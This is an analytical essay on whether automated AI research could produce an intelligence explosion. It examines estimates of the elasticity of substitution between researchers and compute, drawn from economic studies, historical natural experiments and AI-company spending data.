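Whitfill and Wu's conclusion that σ below 1 all but rules out an explosion depends on experimental compute staying fixed while AI labour grows. In an online discussion of their results, a participant argued that an explosion is still possible if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If algorithms of quality A multiply both inputs, the rate of improvement is proportional to

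A^φ × F(A × K, A × L)^λ

where K is the compute for experiments and L the compute that runs AI researchers, both fixed. Doubling both inputs of F doubles its output, so F(A × K, A × L) equals A × F(K, L), and the rate is proportional to A^(φ + λ). Progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1, whatever the value of σ. With the illustrative values used earlier, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the sum is 1.3 and progress explodes even if labour and experiments are strong complements. Complementarity only causes trouble when one input lags behind the other, and here they grow in step.

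Duplicated research, which Trammell stresses, lowers λ. At λ = 0.4 the sum is 0.9, and the explosion disappears without any shortage of compute.

The more vulnerable assumption is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for AI labour. If each 1% improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run only θ% more experiments, with θ between 0 and 1, and σ is below 1, then the slower-growing input determines long-run growth and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + θλ > 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, θ has to exceed 0.625. There is no strong reason to expect θ to be 1, because experiments consist largely of training models, while AI labour consists of running them, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. When the participants used separate equations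 for training and running efficiency, with σ below 1, they found that an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1 for both (leaving aside the unlikely case in which φ itself exceeds 1).

The argument fails completely if experiments must grow in step with frontier models. Whitfill and Wu define the number of frontier experiments as the ratio of research compute to training compute. Better algorithms multiply the effective amount of both by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. θ is therefore zero, and an explosion again requires φ > 1.

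A company could try to avoid this by capping the size of its training runs. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* prompted the suggestion that automated researchers might limit themselves to runs of about 10^25 operations. That would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the smaller scale ran 20 times faster, the company would recover the loss in under three months. The plan depends on the smaller runs being large enough to show what works. In an interview quoted in the same discussion, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that teams can't know in advance whether a trend seen in small models will hold in large ones. And if most gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, research at a fixed scale would also have less to discover.

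Assuming that better algorithms make experiments cheaper makes σ less important, but it also removes most of the evidence that σ is high. If the assumption is right, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than chip prices, and companies' purchases look less responsive to it. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for algorithmic efficiency, which they assumed doubles every eight months, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The inputs then look like mild complements, although the 95% interval, from about 0.7 to 1.1, includes 1, the border between complements and substitutes.

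### Models without the CES function

A model posted on LessWrong in 2026 drops the CES function in favour of an equation for the growth of ideas that also goes back to Charles Jones. Its starting point is that a CES function describes a single period. Even if extra labour can't speed up research much this month, this month's discoveries may make the same chips and researchers more productive next month. In simplified notation, the stock of ideas A grows at a rate proportional to

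A^(−β) × (A^c × K)^κ × (A^d × L)^λ

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, while c and d measure how much new ideas improve the effectiveness of compute and of researchers. If K and L are fixed, progress explodes when cκ + dλ exceeds 1 + β. With β = κ = λ = 0.5, for example, c and d must add up to more than 3. If the two are equal, a 1% larger stock of ideas must make chips and researchers each more than about 1.5% more effective. The model's author acknowledges that these values would be large by historical standards.

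Feedback from ideas to inputs is essential to the question, but σ still matters. Multiplying the two inputs together sets σ to 1, so the equation rules out a ceiling by assumption. Whitfill and Wu's model already includes feedback over time, and it also uses a CES function, which lets σ take any value.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same choice about compute. It combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function but allows no substitution between research tasks, so automating a fraction f of the work with few resources multiplies labour productivity by 1/(1 − f), or 100 at 99% automation. With equal weights and fixed compute, research then runs 10 times as fast, compared with 3.9 times at ρ = −0.4. More than half of the predicted speed-up comes from assuming that σ is 1.

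Sceptics also have an alternative to the CES function, which came up in the discussion of Davidson's post. The CES function is symmetric, so if fixed compute limits what labour can do, fixed labour must also limit what compute can do, and the past decade contradicts that second limit. In an asymmetric model, research output could be proportional to K × g(L), where K is compute, L is labour, and g rises with labour but levels off at, say, ten times its present value. More compute would then always help, as it has since 2012, but on fixed hardware any number of automated researchers could speed up research at most tenfold. Oddly, the model implies that extra labour eventually becomes worthless even if compute grows alongside it. Davidson doesn't find that especially strange, since there may be a best possible way to design an experiment, but he doubts that the limit would take effect before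 research had sped up tenfold.

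## Whether elasticities from the wider economy apply to knowledge work

Neither side of the debate over AI research has a well-measured σ for research, so both use estimates from the wider economy. Epoch AI's 0.7 comes from US manufacturing, and Davidson's range for ρ corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Published estimates span a wider range, and most are for factories or whole countries rather than laboratories.

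### Factories and local wages

The simplest way to estimate σ, from the slope of log(K/L) against log(w/r), is unreliable because technology usually changes at the same time as prices. If E_L and E_K are the effectiveness of a unit of labour and a unit of capital, cost minimisation with a CES function implies

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + (1 − σ) × log(E_L/E_K)

Nobody observes the last term. Suppose E_L/E_K rises by x% whenever w/r rises by 1%. A regression that omits the last term then gives σ + (1 − σ)x instead of σ. If x is 1, the result is 1 whatever the true elasticity. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products cannot separate σ from changes in E_L/E_K. To measure σ, economists need wages or capital prices to vary for a reason unrelated to technology.

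*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, from wage differences between parts of the United States. These differences last for decades, so plants have had time to adapt, and machinery costs roughly the same everywhere. The data cover more than 180,000 manufacturing plants in each census year. Within an industry, plants in high-wage areas spend less on capital relative to labour than those in low-wage areas. The plant-level estimates of σ lie between 0.3 and 0.5. If σ is 0.4, a 10% higher wage lowers the ratio of capital spending to labour spending by about 6%.

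High local wages might reflect better technology or more skilled workers, which would push the estimate towards 1. Oberfield and Raval therefore also estimated the elasticity using only the part of the wage differences that they could predict from outside causes. One was climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Another was the growth of local industries outside manufacturing, which compete for the same workers. The estimates stayed between roughly 0.3 and 0.6.

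### From one plant to a whole industry

An industry can substitute capital for labour even if no plant does. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain a cost advantage, and customers switch to their products. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the elasticity for the industry is

σ_industry = (1 − χ) × σ_plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between plants, and χ (chi) measures how much the plants differ in their use of capital. χ ranges from 0, when all plants spend the same share on capital, to 1, when some use only capital and the rest only labour.

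In 1987, χ averaged about 0.1 and the plant-level elasticity 0.43. The elasticity for switching, adjusted for the materials that plants buy, averaged 2.9. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, matching Oberfield and Raval's average for individual industries. Including switching between industries raises the elasticity to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole. By 2007 the manufacturing-wide elasticity had fallen to 0.54, partly because customers had become less willing to switch.

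Epoch AI's elasticity of 0.7 is at the top of Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7. With equal weights on labour and capital, unlimited labour gives a speed-up of at most 5.9 times at their 1987 elasticity and 2.3 times at their 2007 elasticity. Allowing for plants that open and close, Oberfield and Raval put the manufacturing-wide elasticity between 0.35 and 0.65 on average, so 0.7 looks slightly high.

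The distinction between plant and industry matters for AI research too. A single project may have little room to replace experiments with thinking, but a company can move its researchers to projects that need less compute. Research projects probably differ more in their use of compute than factories differ in their use of machines, since some consist of large training runs and others mostly involve writing software. If χ were 0.3 and the other values stayed the same, σ would be 1.17 and the ceiling would disappear.

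This is a more exact version of Davidson's argument that progress needs only one route around the bottleneck, and it also shows that argument's weak point. In manufacturing, ε is high because one plant's goods can usually replace another's, but better scaffolding may be a poor replacement for a better training method. With χ still at 0.3 but ε at 0.8, σ would be only 0.54. The answer depends on how well one kind of AI progress can replace another, which factory data don't measure.

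Oberfield and Raval also followed individual plants over time. The short-run elasticity within a plant was 0.21 (standard error 0.09), and the implied long-run value was 0.34. This supports Davidson's point that σ rises as firms reorganise, but the rise is modest and the long-run value is still far below 1.

### What 121 studies found

Economists have been estimating σ for more than half a century, and the average published value is close to 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study is weighted equally. About three-quarters of the estimates lie between 0 and 1, 21% are above 1 and 4% are negative.

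Gechert and colleagues argue that publication bias inflates this average. A negative elasticity makes little economic sense, so a researcher who gets one will probably try a different method or leave the result out. Random error makes estimates far too high about as often as far too low, but the high ones are harder to spot because there is no obvious upper limit. If researchers discard only the low estimates, the published average rises.

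The bias should be worst where random error is largest, and the data fit this prediction. On average, an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 is about 0.26 higher than a perfectly precise one would be. Extrapolating to a standard error of zero gives an average elasticity of about 0.5, and four more complex corrections give between 0.43 and 0.55. The number of estimates also jumps suspiciously at the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the narrowest band around the threshold that Gechert and colleagues examined, 30 estimates were above it and only 9 below.

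This pattern could have an innocent explanation if the methods that give imprecise estimates also measure elasticities that really are higher. Gechert and colleagues tested this by using only the differences in precision that come from sample size. The corrected average fell further, to 0.28.

A second correction, for the quality of the methods, depends more on judgement. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, because countries with better technology tend to have both higher wages and higher output per worker, regardless of how easily firms can substitute capital for labour. They also prefer estimates that use data on the cost of capital. Relying on wages alone raises the estimate by 0.2 or more. With all their preferences applied, their estimate of σ is 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.60.

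For those who trust comparisons between countries, the same calculation gives 0.50, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81. Both intervals exclude 1. But the calculation also gives a short-run elasticity of −0.11, which is impossible in theory, so its results are unlikely to be accurate to within 0.1. There is strong evidence that the average is well below 1, but much weaker evidence for 0.3 over 0.5.

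Even if we knew the average elasticity precisely, we would not know σ for a particular kind of work. One of the corrections for publication bias also estimates how much the underlying elasticities vary between studies. It implies that they centre on 0.43, with about one in eight above 1 and about one in five negative. The negative values mean that part of the variation must come from flawed methods rather than real differences between settings. Even so, an industry as unusual as AI research could easily be far from the average.

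These data include little knowledge work. Only about 3% of the estimates are for services, and about 2% are for capital consisting only of information technology. Gechert and colleagues found no systematic difference between services and manufacturing, but they had only about a hundred estimates for services, and services range from shops to laboratories. They found that information technology and other equipment are easier to substitute for labour than capital such as buildings is. For AI research, this would suggest a σ above the average, but it doesn't show which workers the equipment replaces.

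### Estimates above 1

The best-known evidence for substitution is in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013), which uses data on 59 countries from 1975 to 2012. Over that period, the price of investment goods such as machinery fell by about 25% relative to consumer goods, and labour's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points. Labour's share fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. Cheaper capital lowers labour's share of costs only if σ is above 1, and the paper's preferred estimate is about 1.25. At that value, the fall in investment prices explains about half of the fall in labour's share.

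Other trends could produce the same pattern. If profit margins rose most where investment goods fell most in price, labour's share of income would fall there even at σ = 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman allowed for rising profit margins, and their estimate hardly changed. Technology that made capital more effective could also bias the estimate, but they calculated that this bias would be less than 0.05 if the technology followed the pattern of overall productivity growth.

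Karabarbounis and Neiman's method treats each country as moving from one long-run equilibrium to another, so they can use the price of investment goods as a proxy for the cost of using capital. Glover and Short (2019) used the same data on labour shares and investment prices but based their method on the path an economy follows between equilibria, and found an elasticity near or below 1. Gechert and colleagues also consider estimates from comparisons between countries likely to overstate σ. Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate is therefore weak support for treating labour and capital as substitutes, even in the economy as a whole.

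### Equipment and educated workers

All these estimates treat labour as a single input, although a computer may replace a clerk but make an engineer more productive. In 2000, Krusell, Ohanian, Ríos-Rull and Violante estimated separate elasticities for skilled and unskilled workers, distinguished by education. Their model combines equipment with skilled labour in one CES function, then combines the result with unskilled labour in another. Buildings enter separately.

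"Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality" (Krusell et al., 2000) used US data for 1963 to 1992 to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour and 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labour. This difference, which economists call capital–skill complementarity, means that growth in the stock of equipment raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones.

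The main evidence is the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. The supply of skilled labour grew rapidly while that of unskilled labour shrank, which should have lowered the premium. It did fall during the 1970s, but then it rose strongly. The model explains the rise by the growing stock of equipment, which became steadily cheaper.

In *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021) extended the data to 2019. The elasticity between equipment and skilled labour rose to 0.76, or 0.72 if they subtracted depreciation from income before calculating labour's share. The elasticity for unskilled labour was 1.76. In the journal version (2023), they again found little change from the original estimates for equipment as a whole, but much more capital–skill complementarity for information and communications technology, which is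 relevant to work done on computers. However, capital–skill complementarity depends on the gap between the two elasticities, so finding more of it does not by itself show that the elasticity for skilled workers is lower.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The model assumes that the effectiveness of skilled and unskilled workers has no trend, so it attributes any other long-term shift in favour of graduates to equipment. It also uses the higher elasticity for substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed estimates of substitution between these two groups and concluded that the usual values are too high.

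The relevant quantity for AI research is the level of σ for skilled workers, and the extension to 2019 is more informative about it than the new estimate. The stock of equipment grew more than 80-fold between 1963 and 2019. When Ohanian and colleagues kept the elasticities from the earlier period, the model predicted that labour's share of income would rise from an average of about 69% to about 78% by 2019, but the share actually fell. The new estimate is higher mainly because a higher elasticity reduces this error.

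A CES function that described thirty years of data well therefore failed when one input became far more plentiful. Labour's share may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as rising profit margins, in which case the true elasticity need not have changed. But predictions of how abundant equipment would affect labour's share would still have been wrong if they had relied on the earlier estimate. On the updated data, the estimate of σ rose from 0.66 to 0.76, which means unlimited labour could speed up work by at most about 9 times, rather than about 4 times.

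Since 1963, equipment has become more plentiful relative to educated people. Automated researchers would reverse this trend by making cognitive labour more plentiful relative to equipment. The CES function assumes the same σ in both cases, but the historical data cover only the first.

"Skilled labour" is also a broad category that includes teachers, lawyers and managers as well as scientists. The equipment in Ohanian and colleagues' data includes intellectual property such as software and the results of research, so part of what researchers produce counts as capital. The elasticity of 0.76 is more relevant to knowledge work than a factory estimate, but it doesn't measure how a research team trades off thinking against experiments.

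### What carries over to AI research

The table below shows the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour that each main estimate implies, assuming a CES function with equal weights and fixed capital.

| Estimate | σ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias and methods | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Oberfield and Raval, single manufacturing plants | 0.3–0.5 | 1.3–2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias only | 0.5 | 2 |
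| Oberfield and Raval, all US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 2–5 |
| Ohanian and colleagues, equipment and skilled labour | 0.76 | 9 |
| Gechert and colleagues, average before any correction | 0.9 | 512 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman, whole economies | 1.25 | none |

This evidence favours sceptics of an intelligence explosion. The most careful estimates are below 1, and most of them imply a speed-up of less than tenfold. Gechert and colleagues' corrected value of 0.3 is even below the range that Davidson took from the literature.

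A factory elasticity describes how a producer of known goods chooses between workers and machines. A researcher can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary by thinking harder, but an assembly worker cannot do the same for a metal press. This is a reason to expect a higher σ in research, though how much higher depends on how much compute thinking can save, which the two sides dispute.

Methods also change faster in research than in most factories. Oberfield and Raval's main estimates hold the available technology fixed. When they let firms in their model develop new technology in response to higher wages, the long-run elasticity lay between the original estimate and 1. For manufacturing, that range is about 0.5 to 1, with Jones's long-run hypothesis at the upper end. By the same reasoning, σ in AI research would rise towards 1 but not above it. This doesn't show how long the rise would take,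 and developing new research methods may itself require compute.

The fast fall in the price of computing makes it hard to replace the borrowed elasticities with better estimates. As chips have become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, AI tools have made researchers more effective and better algorithms have made chips more effective. The unobserved technology term in the equation for log(K/L) could therefore be as large as the effect of prices. If σ is 0.5 and E_L/E_K rises by 0.8% for each 1% rise in w/r, a simple regression estimates σ as 0.9. If E_L/E_K instead falls by 0.8%, because algorithms improve chips faster than tools improve researchers, the estimate is 0.1. Oberfield and Raval could use lasting regional differences in wages to avoid this problem. Such differences are much smaller among AI companies, which buy similar chips on a world market and compete for the same researchers.

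The borrowed estimates therefore can't settle the dispute. Even a small adjustment for the differences between research and the rest of the economy, such as raising σ from 0.76 to 0.9, would raise the ceiling from 9 to 512.

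## What lost laboratories and lost colleagues do to scientific output

Comparing well-equipped research groups with poorly equipped ones reveals little about the value of equipment, because good scientists attract both talented colleagues and money for machines, and productive groups usually have plenty of each. A few economists have instead studied events that removed scientists or laboratories for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Unlike evidence from factories, these studies concern research itself, though most cover physics, chemistry and biology rather than AI.

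### Dismissals and bombs

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and from 1938 it did the same in Austria. Allied bombs later destroyed many university buildings, mostly in 1944 and 1945. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the two losses affected scientific output. A 10% loss of scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. A 10% loss of physical capital cut it by 0.05 standard deviations, and the reduction faded.

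An earlier draft, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012), covers 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. Output is measured by the number of papers in leading journals, and a standard deviation measures how widely departments in the same subject differ. Göttingen lost 10 of its 16 mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and their bombers could not have aimed at a particular department. Departments with similar prospects therefore suffered very different losses.

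In the draft, departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961, and by 1970 they were publishing slightly more than the others, perhaps because rebuilding had given them newer facilities.

The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the importance of people. The dismissed scientists were unusually productive, and 10% of the staff accounted for about 16% of the papers. The first observation after the war is from 1950, when departments had had five years to rebuild, which makes the bombing look less harmful. Errors in the damage records also push the estimated effect of bombing towards zero. When Waldinger corrected for them using a separate source on damage, the effect of losing 10% of the buildings rose from 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations in 1950, and was still 0.11 in 1961.

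It is also unclear how much of the bombing effect came from lost equipment. Mathematicians need few instruments, yet the effect on them was not detectably different from the effect on chemists, though with only 35 departments per subject, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Offices and libraries also burned, and their loss may explain part of the effect.

The effect of losing scientists lasted so long mainly because departments that had lost good people later hired weaker ones. Staff numbers had recovered by 1980, but the quality of new recruits had not. This matters to anyone running a university, but it has little to do with whether thinking can replace equipment.

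Waldinger warns against concluding that physical capital is unimportant. Post-war reconstruction targeted the bombed departments, and some fields now depend on very expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so a similar loss today might do more lasting harm. AI research is plausibly such a field, since compute takes up most of the budget at the leading companies.

### Fires, floods and irreplaceable equipment

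Losing equipment reduces a modern laboratory's output for longer, at least if the laboratory built the equipment itself. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied 102 fires, floods, break-ins and similar events at research institutions between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events that killed or injured scientists, so that people's working time stayed roughly the same. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads to a scientist in the same field at a similar institution elsewhere, with a similar career stage and publication record.

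Before the disasters, the two groups published at the same rate, nearly four papers a year. Afterwards, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when Baruffaldi and Gaessler weighted papers by journal standing. The gap hadn't closed 15 to 20 years later.

Several details suggest that the loss of equipment caused the decline. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage showed no decline, and those with losses below $100,000 showed no statistically significant decline. The decline was concentrated in papers that listed the laboratory head in the middle or last, the usual place for the person who provides the laboratory. There was no decline in papers where the head was first author, which is evidence against stress or lost motivation as the cause. The number of coauthors per paper hardly changed.

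The effect on output differed greatly by the type of capital lost. Generic capital is anything a laboratory can buy, including fairly specialised instruments with few suppliers. Specialised capital is what scientists make for their own research, such as custom instruments and genetically engineered animals. After a fire in Santa Cruz in 2002, one scientist said that the lost genetic strains "had taken 14 years to develop". Laboratory heads who lost specialised capital, usually along with generic capital, produced about 24% less journal-weighted output on average. Those who lost only generic capital produced about 6% less, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. However, the type of loss was not random, and laboratories that lost specialised capital also tended to suffer somewhat greater damage overall.

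This helps explain why bombed departments recovered and individual scientists often did not. A department can buy new instruments and hire people with new projects, but a scientist who loses the results of fourteen years of breeding can't buy a replacement. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, scientists create specialised capital by spending time working with generic capital. Much of what burned was therefore the product of past labour, which makes its loss hard to classify as a loss of either labour or capital alone.

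Computer chips are generic capital in this sense, while a company's training code and data are closer to specialised capital. The 6% figure doesn't show that AI companies could easily do without chips, because laboratories recovered from generic losses by replacing what they had lost, whereas the debate over a software intelligence explosion concerns a fixed stock of chips. The first two years after a disaster are more relevant, since replacements may not yet have arrived. In those years, losing generic capital reduced output more than losing specialised capital did.

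### Why the loss of one input does not reveal σ

Both studies measure how much output changes when one input changes, which is a first-order effect. Complementarity is a second-order effect, since it is about how the value of one input depends on the amount of the other, so a large first-order effect is compatible with any elasticity of substitution (σ).

If a fire destroys 80% of a laboratory's equipment and its output falls by 16%, a CES function with σ = 0.5 fits the result when capital has a weight of about 5%. A function with σ = 1 and a weight of 11% fits equally well, as does one with σ = 2 and a weight of 15%. We can't determine the right weight from spending data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a survey in which equipment and software made up about 4% of research spending at American universities, but 14% in chemistry and 15%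 in physics. These figures also leave out most specialised capital, because universities record the time spent making it as wages.

Studies of access to new equipment have the same limitation. Baruffaldi and Gaessler cite Helmers and Overman, who found that the Diamond Light Source, a large particle accelerator in Britain that produces intense X-rays for studying materials, raised scientific output in the surrounding area. This shows that access to the machine is valuable, but not whether it would have added more with twice as many scientists nearby. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also cite studies which found that the cost of engineered mice, motion-sensing devices and gene-editing tools can affect who works together and which fields develop. When a change in equipment also changes the workforce, even the first-order effect of the equipment is harder to measure.

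Estimating σ requires data on output when both inputs change and when each changes alone. The table shows the share of output remaining after a loss under a CES function with equal weights.

| σ | Half of one input lost | Half of each input lost | Product of the two separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The column for a single loss hardly varies with σ, so the informative comparison is between the last two columns. If the inputs are complements, a group that loses half of both keeps more of its output than multiplying the two separate effects would predict, because the remaining people need less equipment. If they are substitutes, it keeps less, because neither input can make up for the loss of the other.

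The losses also have to be large. If a group loses 10% of each input, actual and predicted output differ by only 0.3%, even with a σ of 0.5.

### Departments that lost both

German universities come close to providing this experiment. Four chemistry departments from Waldinger's data illustrate the possible combinations:

| Chemistry department | Scientists in 1931 | Dismissed | Buildings destroyed |
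|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Göttingen | 17 | 3 | 0% |
| Giessen | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Karlsruhe (technical university) | 16 | 5 | 100% |

The 2012 draft tests for an interaction between the two losses. In 1950, a department that had lost one scientist and 10% of its buildings published 0.03 standard deviations less than the sum of the separate effects would predict. Waldinger concludes that people and physical capital are complements, but only to a minor degree.

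But this result has the opposite sign from what complementarity predicts. If scientists and laboratories are complements, a department that has already lost scientists has less use for its laboratories, so bombing them should do less additional harm. In a CES function where doubling both inputs doubles output, the combined loss is never larger than the sum of the separate losses, whatever the value of σ. If output less than doubles, the combined loss can be larger, but only when σ is above 1.

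This is poor evidence for substitution, though. The test uses the number of dismissed scientists rather than their share of the department, and large departments tended to lose more people. They also had more papers to lose when bombs destroyed a tenth of their buildings, so department size alone could make the combined loss look larger than the sum. The result is also statistically significant in only one of the four post-war years, and in none of them when Waldinger weights papers by citations. A better test would use each department's percentage loss of staff and the percentage change in its output. It would still only show how scientists and buildings combined in the 1940s, and much of the rebuilding was already under way by the first observation.

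Baruffaldi and Gaessler note that they did not study losses of people alongside losses of equipment. Their data might still give a rough indication of σ if large and small laboratories lost the same share of their capital. If σ is below 1, the loss should reduce output by a larger percentage in laboratories with more people per unit of equipment. But laboratories choose their own size, and larger ones may have better access to replacement equipment, so this comparison would be much weaker than one based on independent losses of people and equipment.

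The war in Ukraine has deprived science of both people and buildings. Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10%. About 5% of the most prolific scientists have published with a foreign affiliation, and the war has physically damaged 22% of the top universities. Data on individual departments could eventually support the test that the German case only partly allows, but separating the effects of the two losses from the war's other effects, such as a drop of more than 40% in collaborations with Russian scientists, would be difficult.

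### Compute and talent in computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues do estimate σ for AI research, but without a natural experiment. They used 136 published results from 2012 to 2021 in two areas of computer vision, recognising what an image shows and locating objects in it. For each result they estimated the compute used and the research team's human capital, and measured progress as the improvement over earlier models used as the standard comparison.

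A 1% increase in compute was associated with about 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with about 0.28–0.30%. Across the various models, these figures imply that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend between 29% and 44% of its research budget on compute, well above the equipment share in most of American science but below the roughly two-thirds that OpenAI spends. The gap might mean that σ is above 1 and companies have shifted towards compute as it became cheaper, or, equally, that computer vision papers are a poor guide to work on large language models.

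To estimate σ, they added one more term to the equation for the logarithm of progress:

½ × ρ × γ × β × (log S − log C)²

S is the team's human capital, C is its compute, and γ and β measure how strongly progress responds to each. The term is zero if σ is 1. If the inputs are complements, ρ is negative, and teams with a lopsided mix of talent and compute make less progress than the simpler equation predicts. The estimates were "very tightly clustered around unity", and slightly above 1 where there was the most data.

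Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against a low ceiling on AI research, but the tight clustering reflects only random error, and systematic errors could be much larger. Compute was not assigned to teams at random, so a team that uses little may have chosen a problem that needs little. In that case, its lopsided mix of inputs does it no harm, and complementarity goes undetected. The equation is also an approximation around σ = 1 and becomes less accurate when σ is far from 1 or the mix of inputs varies widely.

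The measure of human capital is another weakness. It comes from a neural network that Besiroglu and colleagues trained to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' records. They acknowledge that the score has no natural unit. A team with twice the score doesn't necessarily provide twice the labour, yet σ depends on how output responds to proportional changes in labour.

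Most importantly for the debate over AI research, the compute figures cover only the published models, not the trials that led to them. Larger models are generally more accurate, so part of the measured return to compute is the benefit of training a bigger model. A team that ran hundreds of trials to find an efficient design and then published one small model would appear in these data to have used very little compute.

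## Estimates from inside AI companies

AI companies' budgets cover trial runs as well as released models, so they are a better guide to research as a whole than published results are. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that minimises its costs should buy more chips per researcher, and the size of that shift gives an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu applied this method to four leading companies and got two opposite answers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. They list no other estimate of substitution between labour and experimental compute, and they call this one inconclusive.

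### Where the figures come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. These years add up to 25 observations, although the published tables list 27.

Headcounts come from PitchBook, a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay by dividing total staff costs by headcount where they had company accounts, for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They estimated pay for other companies and years from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental rate, per operation, of the chips each company probably used that year. Training compute is the sum of public estimates for the models the company released that year, or the previous year's figure if it released nothing major. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one-third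 of training compute for every company in every year.

Much of this is guesswork, but errors can distort the estimate of σ only if they change over time. For example, if a third of the staff never do research, headcount overstates research labour by the same factor every year, and the slope that measures σ stays the same.

### Two elasticities from the same purchases

The total-compute regression uses the relation between quantities and prices that follows from cost minimisation:

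log(K/H) = constant + σ × log(w/r)

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The frontier regression replaces raw compute with the number of frontier experiments a company can run. If T is training compute, that number is

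E = x × K/T

where x allows for smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. One frontier experiment then costs r × T/x. Putting E and its price into the total-compute equation in place of K and r, and rearranging, gives

log(K/H) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + (1 − σ) × log T

The estimate of σ, again the coefficient on log(w/r), is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but random error could easily account for the difference from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not increase output.

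An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of chips halves relative to wages, a company's training and research compute both grow tenfold, and its headcount rises by two-thirds. Research compute per employee rises sixfold, and spending on it triples relative to spending on staff. Because the company shifted its budget towards compute as it became cheaper, compute and labour look like substitutes, with a σ of about 2.6. But a frontier experiment now needs ten times as much compute, so it costs five times as much relative to wages. Experiments and labour therefore look like complements, with a σ of about 0.3, since the company shifted its budget towards experiments even though they became more expensive.

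Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Version | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) | 27 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) | 11 |
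| Price of compute calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) | 27 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) | 27 |

Allowing for guesswork in the data roughly doubles the standard errors of the main estimates.

The last row addresses the possibility that better research tools raised both researchers' pay and the compute each of them could use, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the relative price that they could predict from local wages for skilled work, which a single company's technology should not affect. But relative prices changed mostly because chips became cheaper, which local wages don't cause. Local wages and relative prices probably fit closely because both followed steady trends over the same period. If so, this check does little to separate the effect of prices from the effect of technology.

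Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 falls on the other side of the line between substitutes and complements. They got that estimate by calculating the price of compute differently. If the price falls faster, the same purchases imply a weaker response to the change in price.

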